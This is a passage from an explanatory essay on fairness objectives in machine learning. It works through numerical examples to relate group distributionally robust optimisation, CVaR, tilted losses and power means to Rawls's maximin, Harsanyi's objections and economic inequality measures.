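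It is unclear how far these findings apply to today's large language models. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* does not settle the question, because its CivilComments classifier uses counts of short word sequences. A developer who builds on a commercial chatbot usually can't retrain its last layer. The chatbot also answers in free text, so an evaluator must decide what counts as a correct answer before computing accuracy for any group.

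## Does group distributionally robust optimisation carry out Rawls's maximin?

Worst-group accuracy describes a finished model. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, applies the same idea during training by making the highest average loss in any group as low as possible. Some machine-learning researchers have linked this kind of training to Rawls, whose difference principle ranks social institutions by how well the least advantaged fare under them. The two rules have the same mathematical form, but Rawls meant his for the basic institutions of a society and did not want people to use maximin for small-scale decisions.

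### From the worst mixture to the worst group

Ordinary training assumes that future users will resemble the people in the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) drops this assumption. The developer specifies a range of populations on which the model might be used, called the uncertainty set, and trains the model to minimise its average loss on whichever population has the highest. In group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, the set contains every possible mixture of the known groups.

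Let L_g be a model's average loss in group g, and let q_g be that group's share of the mixture. The shares are zero or more and add up to 1, so the average loss in the mixture is

q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + q_mL_m

A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, and it reaches that number when all the weight is there. The worst mixture therefore consists of a single group, the one with the highest loss. So group DRO chooses the model that minimises

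max over g of L_g

In the hundred-user example, Model 1 has group losses of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50. Its average loss is 0.16 in the actual population, 0.27 in a population with equal numbers from each group, and 0.50 if only group C remains. Model 2's highest group loss is 0.35, so it does better than Model 1 under group DRO. As long as the loss within each group stays the same, Model 2's average loss cannot exceed 0.35, whatever the mix of users.

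To turn this into maximin, define each group's benefit as a constant minus its loss, B_g = c − L_g. The group with the highest loss then has the lowest benefit:

min over g of B_g = c − max over g of L_g

Minimising the highest loss is therefore the same as maximising the lowest benefit, whatever the constant. Cousins shows that only the worst case and the plain average have this property.

Developers can have two different reasons for using this formula. They may not know who will use the system and want protection against the worst mixture of groups. This is a prudential reason, and it matters less once they know the mixture. Or they may know the mixture exactly and still think that the worst-served group should have priority, which is a claim about justice. Sagawa and colleagues mention equity, but their experiments are about models that rely on misleading cues. Rawls's argument combines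 the two reasons, because he derives a principle of justice from a choice under uncertainty. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) describes his argument as an application of the maximin principle that the statistician Abraham Wald recommended for decisions with uncertain consequences.

### Maximin as a limit of Atkinson's index

Maximin is also what remains of Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent, b*, when inequality aversion grows without limit. Suppose the lowest benefit is m, which is above zero, and a share s of people have it. When ε is above 1, the power 1 − ε is negative, so the lowest benefit produces the largest value of b^(1−ε). The average of these values is then at least s × m^(1−ε) and at most m^(1−ε). Raising everything to the power 1/(1−ε), which is also negative, reverses the order and gives

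m ≤ b* ≤ m × (1/s)^(1/(ε−1))

As ε grows, the exponent 1/(ε−1) approaches zero and the factor after m approaches 1, so b* approaches m.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b* at ε = 10 | 0.641 | 0.780 | 0.650 |
| b* at ε = 100 | 0.512 | 0.665 | 0.650 |
| b* at ε = 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.651 | 0.650 |
| Lowest benefit | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The number of people in the worst position affects b* at every finite ε, but not in the limit as ε goes to infinity. If one person in a million has the lowest benefit, b* at ε = 10 can be more than four times that benefit.

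The table also shows that b* is never equal for Models 2 and 3, although it approaches 0.65 for both. The value of b* tends to the minimum, but its ranking of models tends to leximin, which Heidari and colleagues give as the limit of their welfare measures. According to the economist John Harsanyi's critical review, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), Rawls also preferred leximin where maximin leaves a tie. Group DRO has no rule for breaking ties. Its objective is 0.35 for both models, so training could end at either.

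A developer could add the missing rule by first minimising the highest group loss, then holding it there while minimising the second highest, and so on. This would require a separate round of optimisation for each group and a tolerance for ties, since two training runs rarely reach exactly the same loss.

### The algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm gives every group a weight and updates the weights and the model together. The weights start out equal, and each step goes as follows:

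1. Choose a group at random and draw one of its training examples.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on that example and multiply the group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where η is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, with a larger adjustment if the group has a higher weight.

In practice the developer uses small batches instead of single examples. With Model 1's losses, η set to 1 and each group sampled once per round, the weights of groups A, B and C are 28, 31 and 41 per cent after one round. If the losses did not change, the weights would be 2, 5 and 94 per cent after ten rounds, and the model would be learning almost entirely from group C. In a real run, C's loss falls as the model learns from it, so C's weight grows more slowly. If another group's loss becomes the highest, weight starts to shift from C to that group.

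An earlier algorithm for group DRO switched to the worst group at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They prove that, if the loss is convex, the expected error of their own algorithm shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of steps, so taking four times as many steps halves the bound on the error. The proof does not cover the neural networks in their experiments, because their losses are not convex. The algorithm adds less than 5 per cent to the running time.

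With convex losses, there are always fixed group weights that would let ordinary training solve the same problem, but finding them is as hard as solving the original problem. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues prove this with a small counterexample, which works like the following choice among three models.

| | Loss in group 1 | Loss in group 2 | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
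| Model F | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model G | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model H | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Group DRO chooses H, which no fixed group weights would select. If group 1 has weight w and group 2 has weight 1 − w, the weighted losses of F and G are 1 − w and w, and at least one of these is always 0.5 or less. H's weighted loss is 0.6 for any w, so it is never the lowest.

### Why large networks failed at first

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary training on two photograph datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and one text dataset, MultiNLI. They used ResNet-50, a standard image network, for the photographs and BERT for the text. With the usual settings, group DRO did not help on CelebA and barely helped on MultiNLI.

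As with the fairness penalties on CelebA, the large networks fitted nearly every training example and made their mistakes on new examples. Training accuracy was at least 99 per cent in every group under both methods. When every group's training loss is close to zero, a model that minimises the average loss has already minimised the highest group loss.

The researchers then kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. One way was to make the usual penalty on large parameter values 1,000 times stronger for CelebA and 10,000 times stronger for Waterbirds. Another was to stop training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

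| Dataset and settings | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

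Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly under standard settings, but group DRO was 17 points better on Waterbirds under those settings. Their explanation fits the other results well. A network that cannot fit all its training data has to make some mistakes, and the two methods distribute them differently among the groups. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training got 36 per cent of the worst group's training images right, while group DRO got 97.5 per cent. This also explains why restricting the network made ordinary training worse for the rare groups in both image datasets.

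Small groups still lost more accuracy between training and testing. On Waterbirds, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. To allow for this, the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. A group of 100 examples then receives ten times the adjustment of a group of 10,000. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent. On CelebA, the gain was only 1.1 points. Setting C too high improved results for the small groups but worsened them for the large ones.

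It is less clear how much of the improvement depends on maximin itself. A simpler method draws training examples from every group equally often, without tracking which group is doing worst. After tuning all three methods, Sagawa and colleagues obtained these worst-group accuracies:

| | Ordinary training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
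| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling achieved more than 85 per cent of group DRO's gain. Group DRO's remaining leads of 3.4 and 5.6 points are about two standard errors or less, assuming independent test results. Adjusting the weights in response to the losses made much difference only on MultiNLI. There, equal sampling seems to have overemphasised the rarest group, which the network learned almost perfectly while learning others less well.

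### Users who leave

A year earlier, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) had made the connection with Rawls directly in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They present their work as an instance of his theory in which predictive accuracy is the resource to distribute. They also borrow his stability argument, that a society which does as well as it can for its worst-off group gives that group a reason to support it. In their model, people whom a system serves badly stop using it.

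Each round, some of a group's users stay and new ones arrive. In the simplest version, the share who leave equals the group's error rate:

users next round = users now × (1 − error rate) + new users

If 1,000 new people arrive each round, a group with a 10 per cent error rate settles at 10,000 users, and one with a 20 per cent error rate settles at 5,000. The developer then retrains the system on data from the remaining users. Because the badly served group contributes less data, ordinary training gives it less weight, its error rate rises, and more of its members leave.

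This can happen even if the groups start out equal. Suppose half the users want the answer −1 and half want 1, the system must give everyone the same number, and the loss is the distance from what a person wants. An answer of 0 gives both groups a loss of 1. But if chance makes the groups 51 and 49 per cent of users, the answer that minimises average loss is the majority's number, which gives the majority a loss of 0 and the minority a loss of 2. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a less extreme case, with a classifier that initially served two groups of equal size equally well. On most runs, one group's accuracy began to fall rapidly after about 300 rounds of ordinary retraining.

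Their remedy does not need group labels. The developer chooses the share of the smallest group worth protecting, say 20 per cent, and trains for the worst population within a set statistical distance of the data. The distance is large enough to include any group of at least that size. In practice, the method ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold and gives the others more weight the further their loss is above it. This caps the average loss of every group of at least the chosen size, whoever its members are. In the simulation, accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent for both groups.

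They also tested the method on people, with an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets in different mixtures of the two dialects. Then 1,000 online workers each retyped ten tweets with help from one of the models, rated their satisfaction and said whether they would use the system again. For the minority dialect, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would use the system again from 0.70 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for the other dialect.

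These results are encouraging, but the researchers did not observe users leaving or staying over time. Instead, they put the survey answers into their model of user numbers. They also assigned the tweets, so workers were reacting to typing a dialect that was not necessarily their own.

The limit on each group's loss can be too loose to be useful when a group that the system serves well on average contains a few examples with very high losses, because training then concentrates on those examples. Mislabelled or malicious data can look just like a neglected minority. For such reasons Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for decisions on loans, crime or admissions, where the people it protects may not be those who have suffered discrimination. They also leave open whether Rawls was right.

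### What does the difference principle distribute?

Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, separates a theory of distributive justice into a measure (what to distribute) and a rule (how to distribute it). Group DRO uses Rawls's rule but replaces his measure, primary goods (which include rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth), with prediction loss.

Lundgard argues that accuracy, like income, is useful for getting other things but is not what people ultimately want. In his example, a hiring platform corrects for past discrimination by sending more application tests to disadvantaged candidates. Blind candidates get their fair share of tests, but if the tests do not work with screen-reading software, they are no closer to a job, and an evaluator who counted only the tests would miss this. The philosopher Amartya Sen made the same objection to Rawls's primary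 goods, arguing that people need different amounts of a resource to achieve the same things. Replacing primary goods with accuracy makes the problem worse, because accuracy covers much less of what matters to people. Lundgard also argues that systems modelled on the difference principle can still expose racial minorities to stereotypes and other psychological harms that the systems' measures do not detect.

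Maximin requires knowing who is worst off, and accuracy has the practical advantage of making this clear because it is a single number. When the measure includes income, liberties and opportunities, it is often unclear who is worst off, since someone can have more of one and less of another.

*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) points out that Rawls also put equal basic liberties and equality of opportunity ahead of the difference principle, so a gain for the worst off cannot justify violating them. Group DRO has no counterpart to these priorities. If the only way to lower the worst group's loss were to collect its members' private messages, doing so would improve the objective. The same paper concludes that Rawls's theory is not meant to govern every algorithmic decision. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) similarly says that researchers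 defend fairness metrics with principles for the basic structure of society, and that it is an open question whether those principles can justify a metric for a single system.

An AI system might still be large enough for Rawls's concerns to apply. If a government used one model to decide everyone's eligibility for income support, the model would be part of how a basic institution distributes primary goods. Even then, the difference principle would apply to the whole scheme of taxes and benefits. The scheme might do best for the poorest if the model were somewhat less accurate but much cheaper to run.

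### Groups, individuals and losses

Group DRO compares group averages, so it can neglect very badly served individuals in a group that does well overall. Harsanyi takes the difference principle to be about the worst-off individual, and on that reading group DRO clearly departs from Rawls. But Rawls had a group in mind, the lowest income class. People belong to this class because they are badly off, whereas developers usually define groups by other features, such as gender or the background of a photograph. Hashimoto and colleagues' method, which needs no group labels, is in one way closer to Rawls because it concentrates on whoever has the highest losses. However, a high loss on one request may be bad luck, while people tend to stay in the lowest income class.

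Averaging within groups also means that the choice of loss can affect the result. When maximin is applied to individuals, any scale that keeps people in the same order identifies the same person as worst off. For example, the person with the highest loss also has the highest squared loss. But the group with the highest average loss may not have the highest average squared loss.

Most classifiers train on the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose an overconfident model is right 90 per cent of the time for the worst group, each time with p = 0.9, but gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.01 when it is wrong. Its average loss is 0.56. A cautious model is right 80 per cent of the time with p = 0.8, and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 when it is wrong. Its average loss is 0.36, so group DRO selects the cautious model,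 even though it makes twice as many mistakes. This choice may be sensible if people act on the probabilities, but not if they see only the answers. The autocomplete experiment found a similar mismatch. Satisfaction with autocomplete in the minority dialect was higher than the training loss would lead one to expect, and workers' comments indicated that they valued completed slang more than completed common words.

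### When a group's errors cannot fall

Some groups have high losses that no model can remove. A speech recogniser will make mistakes for people who call from noisy streets, however many of their calls it is trained on. If such a group has the highest loss, group DRO concentrates on that group and gives no weight to improvements for everyone else.

Suppose a recogniser serves groups M and N. A model serving only M could achieve a loss of 0.05, but one serving only N could not get below 0.40. The developer can choose between two shared models, J and K. A group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss that any available model could achieve for it.

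| | Loss, group M | Loss, group N | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model J | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Model K | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

Group DRO selects K over J, which lowers N's loss by 0.02 but makes M's three and a half times as high. Minimising the highest regret selects J instead, because N's loss under J is already close to the lowest it can get. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists minimax regret, proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage, and Wald's maximin as separate rules for choices without known probabilities.

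Using regret also has drawbacks. The developer must estimate the lowest attainable loss for each group, which is hardest for small groups with little data. Adding a model that would not itself be selected can also change the regret rule's choice. Suppose a new model could reduce N's loss to 0.10 but raised M's to 0.90. Neither rule would select it, but N's regret would now be 0.33 under J and 0.31 under K, so the regret rule would switch from J to K.

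More seriously, regret leaves out disadvantages that come from the developer's own choices. N's loss may be stuck at 0.40 because the company supports only expensive microphones, or because it never recorded information that would help predict outcomes for N. N's regret can still be small, because it compares N's loss only with what is possible using the existing data. Rawls's principle counts these disadvantages, since it ranks arrangements by how well the worst off actually fare. Someone who uses regret is therefore no longer applying maximin to benefits, though regret is often the better choice for noisy data. Reporting both N's loss and its regret would help readers see how much of the loss the developer has treated as unavoidable.

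### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi used a device like the veil of ignorance in 1953, before Rawls, but concluded that rational people behind it would choose the society with the highest average utility, because they would assume an equal chance of becoming anyone. He objected to maximin mainly because it makes a choice depend entirely on the worst possible outcome, no matter how unlikely. In his example, someone in New York offered an excellent job in Chicago would have to turn it down for a tedious one at home, because the plane might crash.

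Group DRO has the same feature. A group that makes up one user in a million can determine which model is chosen if it has the highest loss, but it loses all influence once its last user leaves.

In one of Harsanyi's moral examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. According to Harsanyi, under the difference principle the doctor must give the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the other patient would gain far more from it.

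A version for the hundred users would add a Model 4 with a success rate of 0.66 for everyone. Maximin ranks it above Model 2 because group C's rate rises from 0.65 to 0.66. If each of the hundred users made one request, replacing Model 2 with Model 4 would mean 16.1 fewer successes on average for groups A and B and 0.1 more for group C. Model 4 scores higher on Atkinson's measure only if ε is above about 152.

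Rawls answered that favouring one person over another because the first would benefit more treats the other as a mere means, which Kant forbade. Harsanyi found this forced, since denying someone a resource is not the same as using them. He added that, even if it were, sacrificing one person's important need to another's trivial need would violate Kant's principle even more. Rawls also warned that counterexamples show only that a theory is wrong somewhere, and that what matters is which theory is best overall. Harsanyi replied that his examples concern the theory's most basic principle. Harsanyi's arguments seem stronger here.

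A more effective answer is Rawls's 1974 statement that maximin was not meant for small-scale matters, such as how a doctor should treat patients. He also thought it a reasonable rule for choosing under uncertainty only when the person choosing has no sound basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and could not accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. The choice of a society's founding principles may meet these conditions, but choices about most AI products do not. Developers can usually estimate how large each group is, and users of a speech recogniser benefit a good deal when its success rate rises from 0.80 to 0.95. This answer therefore defends Rawls against the antibiotic example, but it also means that his argument does not support most uses of group DRO.

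Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed more about morality than about decision theory. Rawls excluded probabilities to model people as autonomous and bound by reciprocity, while Harsanyi assigned equal probabilities to express an ideal of impersonality. If so, a developer cannot settle the dispute by showing that one of their rules is irrational.

Harsanyi's objection may matter less for group DRO in practice than his examples suggest. In Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points relative to ordinary training and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. Someone with only a moderate concern for badly served groups could accept that trade-off. Harsanyi himself believed that Rawls's theory and utilitarianism would agree in most situations. The objection applies when a further small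 gain for the worst group requires a large loss for other groups, and nothing in the training objective limits that loss.

### Maximin for conflicting preferences

Language models raise a further difficulty because people disagree about what a good answer is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A single reward model fitted to everyone's choices mostly reflects the majority's preferences.

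Two methods from 2024 apply maximin to this problem. MaxMin-RLHF fits separate reward models for groups with different preferences and trains the language model to raise the lowest average reward of any group. Group robust preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model and gives more weight to groups with high losses, much as Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm does.

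Suppose 80 users want short answers and 20 want long ones, and each user has a reward of 1 for the preferred kind and 0 for the other. A model that always gives short answers has an average reward of 0.8, but the minority gets nothing. Under maximin, the model would choose between short and long answers at random, with equal probability. Both groups would then have an expected reward of 0.5, so the average would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. If medium-length answers gave everyone 0.7, a model trained for maximin would give those instead, while one trained for the average would still give only short answers. If the system can tell the users apart, it can give each of them the kind they want, so the two groups' interests don't conflict.

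Using learned rewards as the measure of benefit also makes it harder to identify who is worst off. Comparisons show only differences in reward, so adding 2 to all of the minority's rewards would fit their choices equally well. Their rewards would then be 2 for a short answer and 3 for a long one. The majority would always have the lowest reward, and maximin would give everyone short answers. The constant c in the earlier derivation did not affect the result because it was the same for every group. Here each group can have its own constant, so the developer has to judge which starting points count as equal and set a common zero there, for example by measuring rewards relative to a reference model's answers.

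Working directly with comparisons avoids the arbitrary constants but brings back errors that no model can eliminate. If the members of one group split evenly on every pair of answers, no model can predict their choices better than a coin toss, so the group's average log loss cannot go below ln 2, or 0.69, while a unanimous group's loss can approach zero. Maximin would then give most of the weight to the divided group, even though it has no shared preference for the model to satisfy. Subtracting each group's lowest attainable loss would prevent this, provided the developer has enough comparisons from each group to tell real disagreement from a poorly fitted model.

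## What lies between the average and the worst-off group?

Ordinary training gives every user the same weight, while group DRO can end up giving all the weight to one group. Several training objectives lie between these extremes, and each corresponds to an inequality measure that economists already use. Each also has a setting that lets a developer choose how much extra weight the worst-served users get.

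In the hundred-user example, a user's loss is the share of their requests that fail. The losses for groups A, B and C are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50 under Model 1, and 0.15, 0.20 and 0.35 under Model 2. Model 1 has the lower average loss (0.16 against 0.18) and Model 2 has the lower worst-group loss, so the preferred model under each objective must change from Model 1 to Model 2 at some setting.

### A limit on how unequal the weights can be

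Group DRO looks for the mixture of groups with the highest average loss. A milder rule also looks for the worst weights, but doesn't let them stray too far from equality. Let qᵢ be the weight on user i, where no weight is negative and the average weight is 1. The chi-square version of robust optimisation allows any weights for which

½ × average of (qᵢ − 1)² ≤ ρ

Because the weights average 1, the left-hand side is the GE(2) of the weights. If ρ is 0, the weights must be equal and the objective is the average loss. If ρ is 4.5, all the weight can go to the ten users in group C.

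The worst weights are easy to find. With any weights, the weighted average loss is the mean loss plus the average of (qᵢ − 1)(Lᵢ − mean). For a given amount of inequality in the weights, that second term is largest when each person's extra weight is proportional to how far their loss is above the mean:

qᵢ = 1 + √(2ρ) × (Lᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Putting these weights back into the average gives

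robust loss = mean + √(2ρ × variance) = mean × (1 + 2√(ρ × GE(2)))

where GE(2) is now the inequality of the losses. Model 1's losses have a standard deviation of 0.12 and a GE(2) of 0.281, so at ρ = 0.5 its robust loss is 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28. Model 2's is 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.24. Model 2 has the lower robust loss whenever ρ is above about 0.056.

GE(2) is a relative index, but the penalty is absolute because multiplying by the mean cancels the division by the mean. An evaluator who counts successes instead starts with a mean of 0.84 and subtracts the same penalty of 0.12. The result is 0.72, which equals 1 minus the robust loss.

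The formula holds only while none of the weights it gives is negative, which for both models means ρ can be at most 2. When ρ is above 2, the true robust loss is lower than the formula's value. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) shows that the difference is at most 2ρ times the range of the losses.

A developer who ignored the condition and penalised the standard deviation could reward levelling down. At ρ = 4.5 the formula gives Model 1 a score of 0.52, which is worse than any user's loss. If group A's loss then rose from 0.10 to 0.14 and nobody gained, the score would improve to 0.51. The true robust loss would stay at 0.50, because with non-negative weights a higher loss for anyone can never improve the result. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) notes that the robust version penalises only the downside. It is also convex whenever the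 loss is, unlike a plain variance penalty.

Duchi and Namkoong mainly wanted models that do well on new data, rather than fairness, and a model whose losses vary a lot is harder to judge from a sample. They therefore divided ρ by the number of training examples, n. With ρ at 5 and n at 10,000, the penalty is about 3 per cent of the standard deviation, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows. Someone who cares about inequality itself would have to keep the limit fixed as n grows. Even so, Duchi and Namkoong reported that their method improved results on rare classes and made results on common ones only slightly worse.

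The choice of chi-square matters little if the limit on how far the weights can move is small. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that most other smooth measures of that distance then lead to a similar penalty on the variance.

### The average of the worst-served share

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, comes from finance, where it measures the average loss in the worst cases. Here it is the average loss among the worst-served share s of users. Under Model 1 the worst-served 30 per cent are groups C and B, so

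CVaR = (10 × 0.50 + 20 × 0.20) / 30 = 0.30

The figure for Model 2 is 0.25. CVaR equals the average loss at s = 1 and approaches the highest loss as s shrinks. Model 2 does better when s is below 0.6.

If benefit is 1 minus loss, CVaR can be read off the generalised Lorenz curve. Dividing the curve's height at s by s gives the mean benefit of that share, so

CVaR = 1 − (height of the generalised Lorenz curve at s) / s

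For Model 1, the height of the generalised Lorenz curve at the bottom 30 per cent is 0.25 × 0.84 = 0.21, so CVaR is 1 − 0.21/0.3 = 0.30. Because CVaR at any s is 1 minus the curve's height at s divided by s, one system has a higher curve than another exactly when it has a lower CVaR at every s. CVaR at a single s depends on only one point of the curve, so it doesn't change if benefit moves between two people who both stay inside the worst-served share, or both stay outside it.

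CVaR can also be described in terms of weights. In *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025), it is the highest average loss under any reweighting that gives no group more than 1/s times its usual weight. At s = 0.1, the limit is ten times the usual weight.

To train with CVaR, a developer doesn't need to sort the users at each step. It equals the lowest value, over all thresholds r, of

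r + (1/s) × average of max(Lᵢ − r, 0)

so the developer can adjust the model and r together. Anyone whose loss is below r has no influence on that step.

In *Fairness risk measures*, Williamson and Menon (2019) proposed applying CVaR to the average losses of groups. They pointed out that its two limits are Rawls's maximin and, if the groups have equal weight, Harsanyi's principle. They tested it on the Adult income data with gender as the group, using 100 random splits and nine settings from s = 0.9 down to s = 0.1. The classifier's rates of recognising high earners became closer for men and women, but its accuracy fell.

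Five of the test's nine settings were equivalent, which made it less informative. With two equally weighted groups, the worst-served half is the worse-off group, so every setting from 0.5 down amounts to group DRO.

CVaR is more useful when there are many groups. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) uses it in audits, where it ranges from the average gap across groups to the largest gap. CVaR is also less sensitive to chance than the minimum. In the earlier example of ten groups, each with a true accuracy of 0.80 and 100 test cases, the expected average accuracy of the worst three groups is about 0.76, compared with 0.74 for the worst group.

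### Tilted losses

A third objective takes the exponential of every loss, averages, and converts the result back with a logarithm:

tilted loss = (1/t) × ln(average of e^(tLᵢ))

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021) studied this objective in detail in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*. The tilted loss approaches the average loss as t approaches zero and the highest loss as t grows. When t is small, it is approximately the average loss plus t/2 times the variance of the losses. At t = 5, the tilted loss is 0.214 for Model 1 and 0.191 for Model 2. The two models tie at about t = 2.8.

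In training, each example has a weight proportional to e^(tL). At t = 5 an example from group C under Model 1 counts e² or 7.4 times as much as one from group A. Li and colleagues show that the tilted loss is also a form of robust optimisation. It is the highest value, over all weights, of

weighted average loss − (1/t) × average of qᵢ ln qᵢ

The last term is the Theil index of the weights. The tilted loss therefore penalises one generalised entropy index of the weights, while chi-square optimisation limits another.

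Economists know the same formula as the Kolm-Pollak measure, after Kolm and the economist Robert Pollak. If benefit is a constant minus loss, the Kolm-Pollak equally distributed equivalent is

b* = −(1/t) × ln(average of e^(−tbᵢ)) = constant − tilted loss

and the matching inequality index is the mean benefit minus b*, or the tilted loss minus the mean loss. This is 0.054 for Model 1 and 0.011 for Model 2 at t = 5. Like the variance, this index is absolute.

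*Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups* (Sheriff and Maguire, 2014) argues that the Atkinson index is inappropriate for bad outcomes such as pollution, and that the Kolm-Pollak index is convenient for ranking both good and bad outcomes. The same problem arises with a model's errors, because they are also bad outcomes.

The drawback is that t depends on the unit of loss. If a developer recorded losses as percentages and left t at 5, the tilted loss would almost equal the highest loss. CVaR and the chi-square objective don't have this problem, because doubling every loss doubles both.

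### Weights that depend on rank

The Gini coefficient weights people by their rank, and a generalised Gini welfare function does the same with any weights that fall from the worst served to the best served:

welfare = w₁b₍₁₎ + w₂b₍₂₎ + … + wₙb₍ₙ₎

where b₍₁₎ is the lowest benefit and b₍ₙ₎ the highest. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on b₍₁₎ gives maximin. If the weights are equal for the worst-served share and zero for everyone else, the function is one minus CVaR, again taking benefit as one minus loss.

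The expected lowest benefit among k users drawn at random gives a convenient family of measures. It equals the mean when k is 1 and the Sen mean when k is 2, and it approaches the minimum as k grows. For k = 5, the chance of drawing at least one user from group C is 41 per cent, and the chance of drawing someone from group B but nobody from C is 42 per cent. Model 1's welfare is therefore 0.41 × 0.50 + 0.42 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.90, or about 0.694, compared with 0.747 for Model 2. Model 2 already leads narrowly at k = 2.

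*Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) explains that every generalised Gini function is a weighted average of points on the generalised Lorenz curve, whereas CVaR uses only one point. The paper also warns against minimising the Gini coefficient, because the solution may leave room to make some people better off without harming anyone. Maximising a generalised Gini function with positive weights avoids this problem.

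It can also break the ties that group DRO leaves. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the function approaches leximin if each weight is vastly larger than the next. Even a tiny positive weight on groups A and B puts Model 2 above Model 3.

Recent work applies these functions to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error over many steps and the result may affect several users. The developer must choose whether to average before or after computing welfare. Suppose one policy serves only one of two users each day, chosen at random, with a benefit of 1, while another gives both users 0.4 every day. Under maximin, the first policy's daily welfare is always 0, but each user's expected benefit is 0.5, so the welfare of the expected benefits is 0.5. The second policy scores 0.4 either way. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment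 for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that only the welfare of expected benefits properly guarantees fair treatment. That measure is the natural choice if the users come back every day. If each user needs the system only once, the first policy leaves someone with nothing, and the argument for it is that both users had an equal chance, as in a fair lottery.

### Power means and federated learning

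In federated learning, many phones or hospitals train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. Because their data differ, the model may work much better for some than for others. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019) addresses this by borrowing from the "α-fair" rule, which communications engineers use to divide a network's capacity among users. The rule maximises Atkinson's welfare function, with α playing the role of ε, and therefore also maximises b*.

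Federated training uses losses instead of benefits, so the method minimises the sum of L^(q+1)/(q+1), where q is zero or more. This is equivalent to minimising malfare, Cousins's power mean of losses, with p = q + 1. At q = 2, the power mean is 0.246 for Model 1 and 0.202 for Model 2. The two models tie when q is about 0.7.

*Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) calls the link between the two rules only an analogy, because the federated version sets ε to −q and replaces benefits with losses. The analogy fails at ε = 1, a common choice in engineering. There the method would minimise the average logarithm of the losses, which may not be convex. It would also be unfair, since a small reduction in errors would count five times as much for a user in group A as for one in group C.

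For positive q, the weight on each loss is proportional to L^q, so the relative weight of two groups depends on the ratio of their losses, whereas with the tilted loss it depends on the difference. When the speech recogniser's error rates fell from 20 and 10 per cent to 4 and 1 per cent, the worse-served group's relative weight doubled from 2 to 4 with q = 1, but fell from 1.65 to 1.16 with the tilted loss at t = 5. If t is kept fixed, the tilted loss therefore approaches a plain average as errors become rare.

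### How much weight does a bad label get?

All these objectives can prefer Model 2, so the example of the hundred users gives little reason to choose among them. They differ much more in how bad data affects them. Suppose a training set has 99 examples with a log loss of 0.2 each and one mislabelled example with a log loss of 5. The last column shows the mislabelled example's share of the total weight in the next training step if the developer applies the objective to single examples.

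| Objective | Model 1 | Model 2 | Prefers Model 2 when | Weight on the bad label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.160 | 0.180 | never | 1% |
| Chi-square, ρ = 0.5 | 0.280 | 0.240 | ρ is above 0.056 | 11% |
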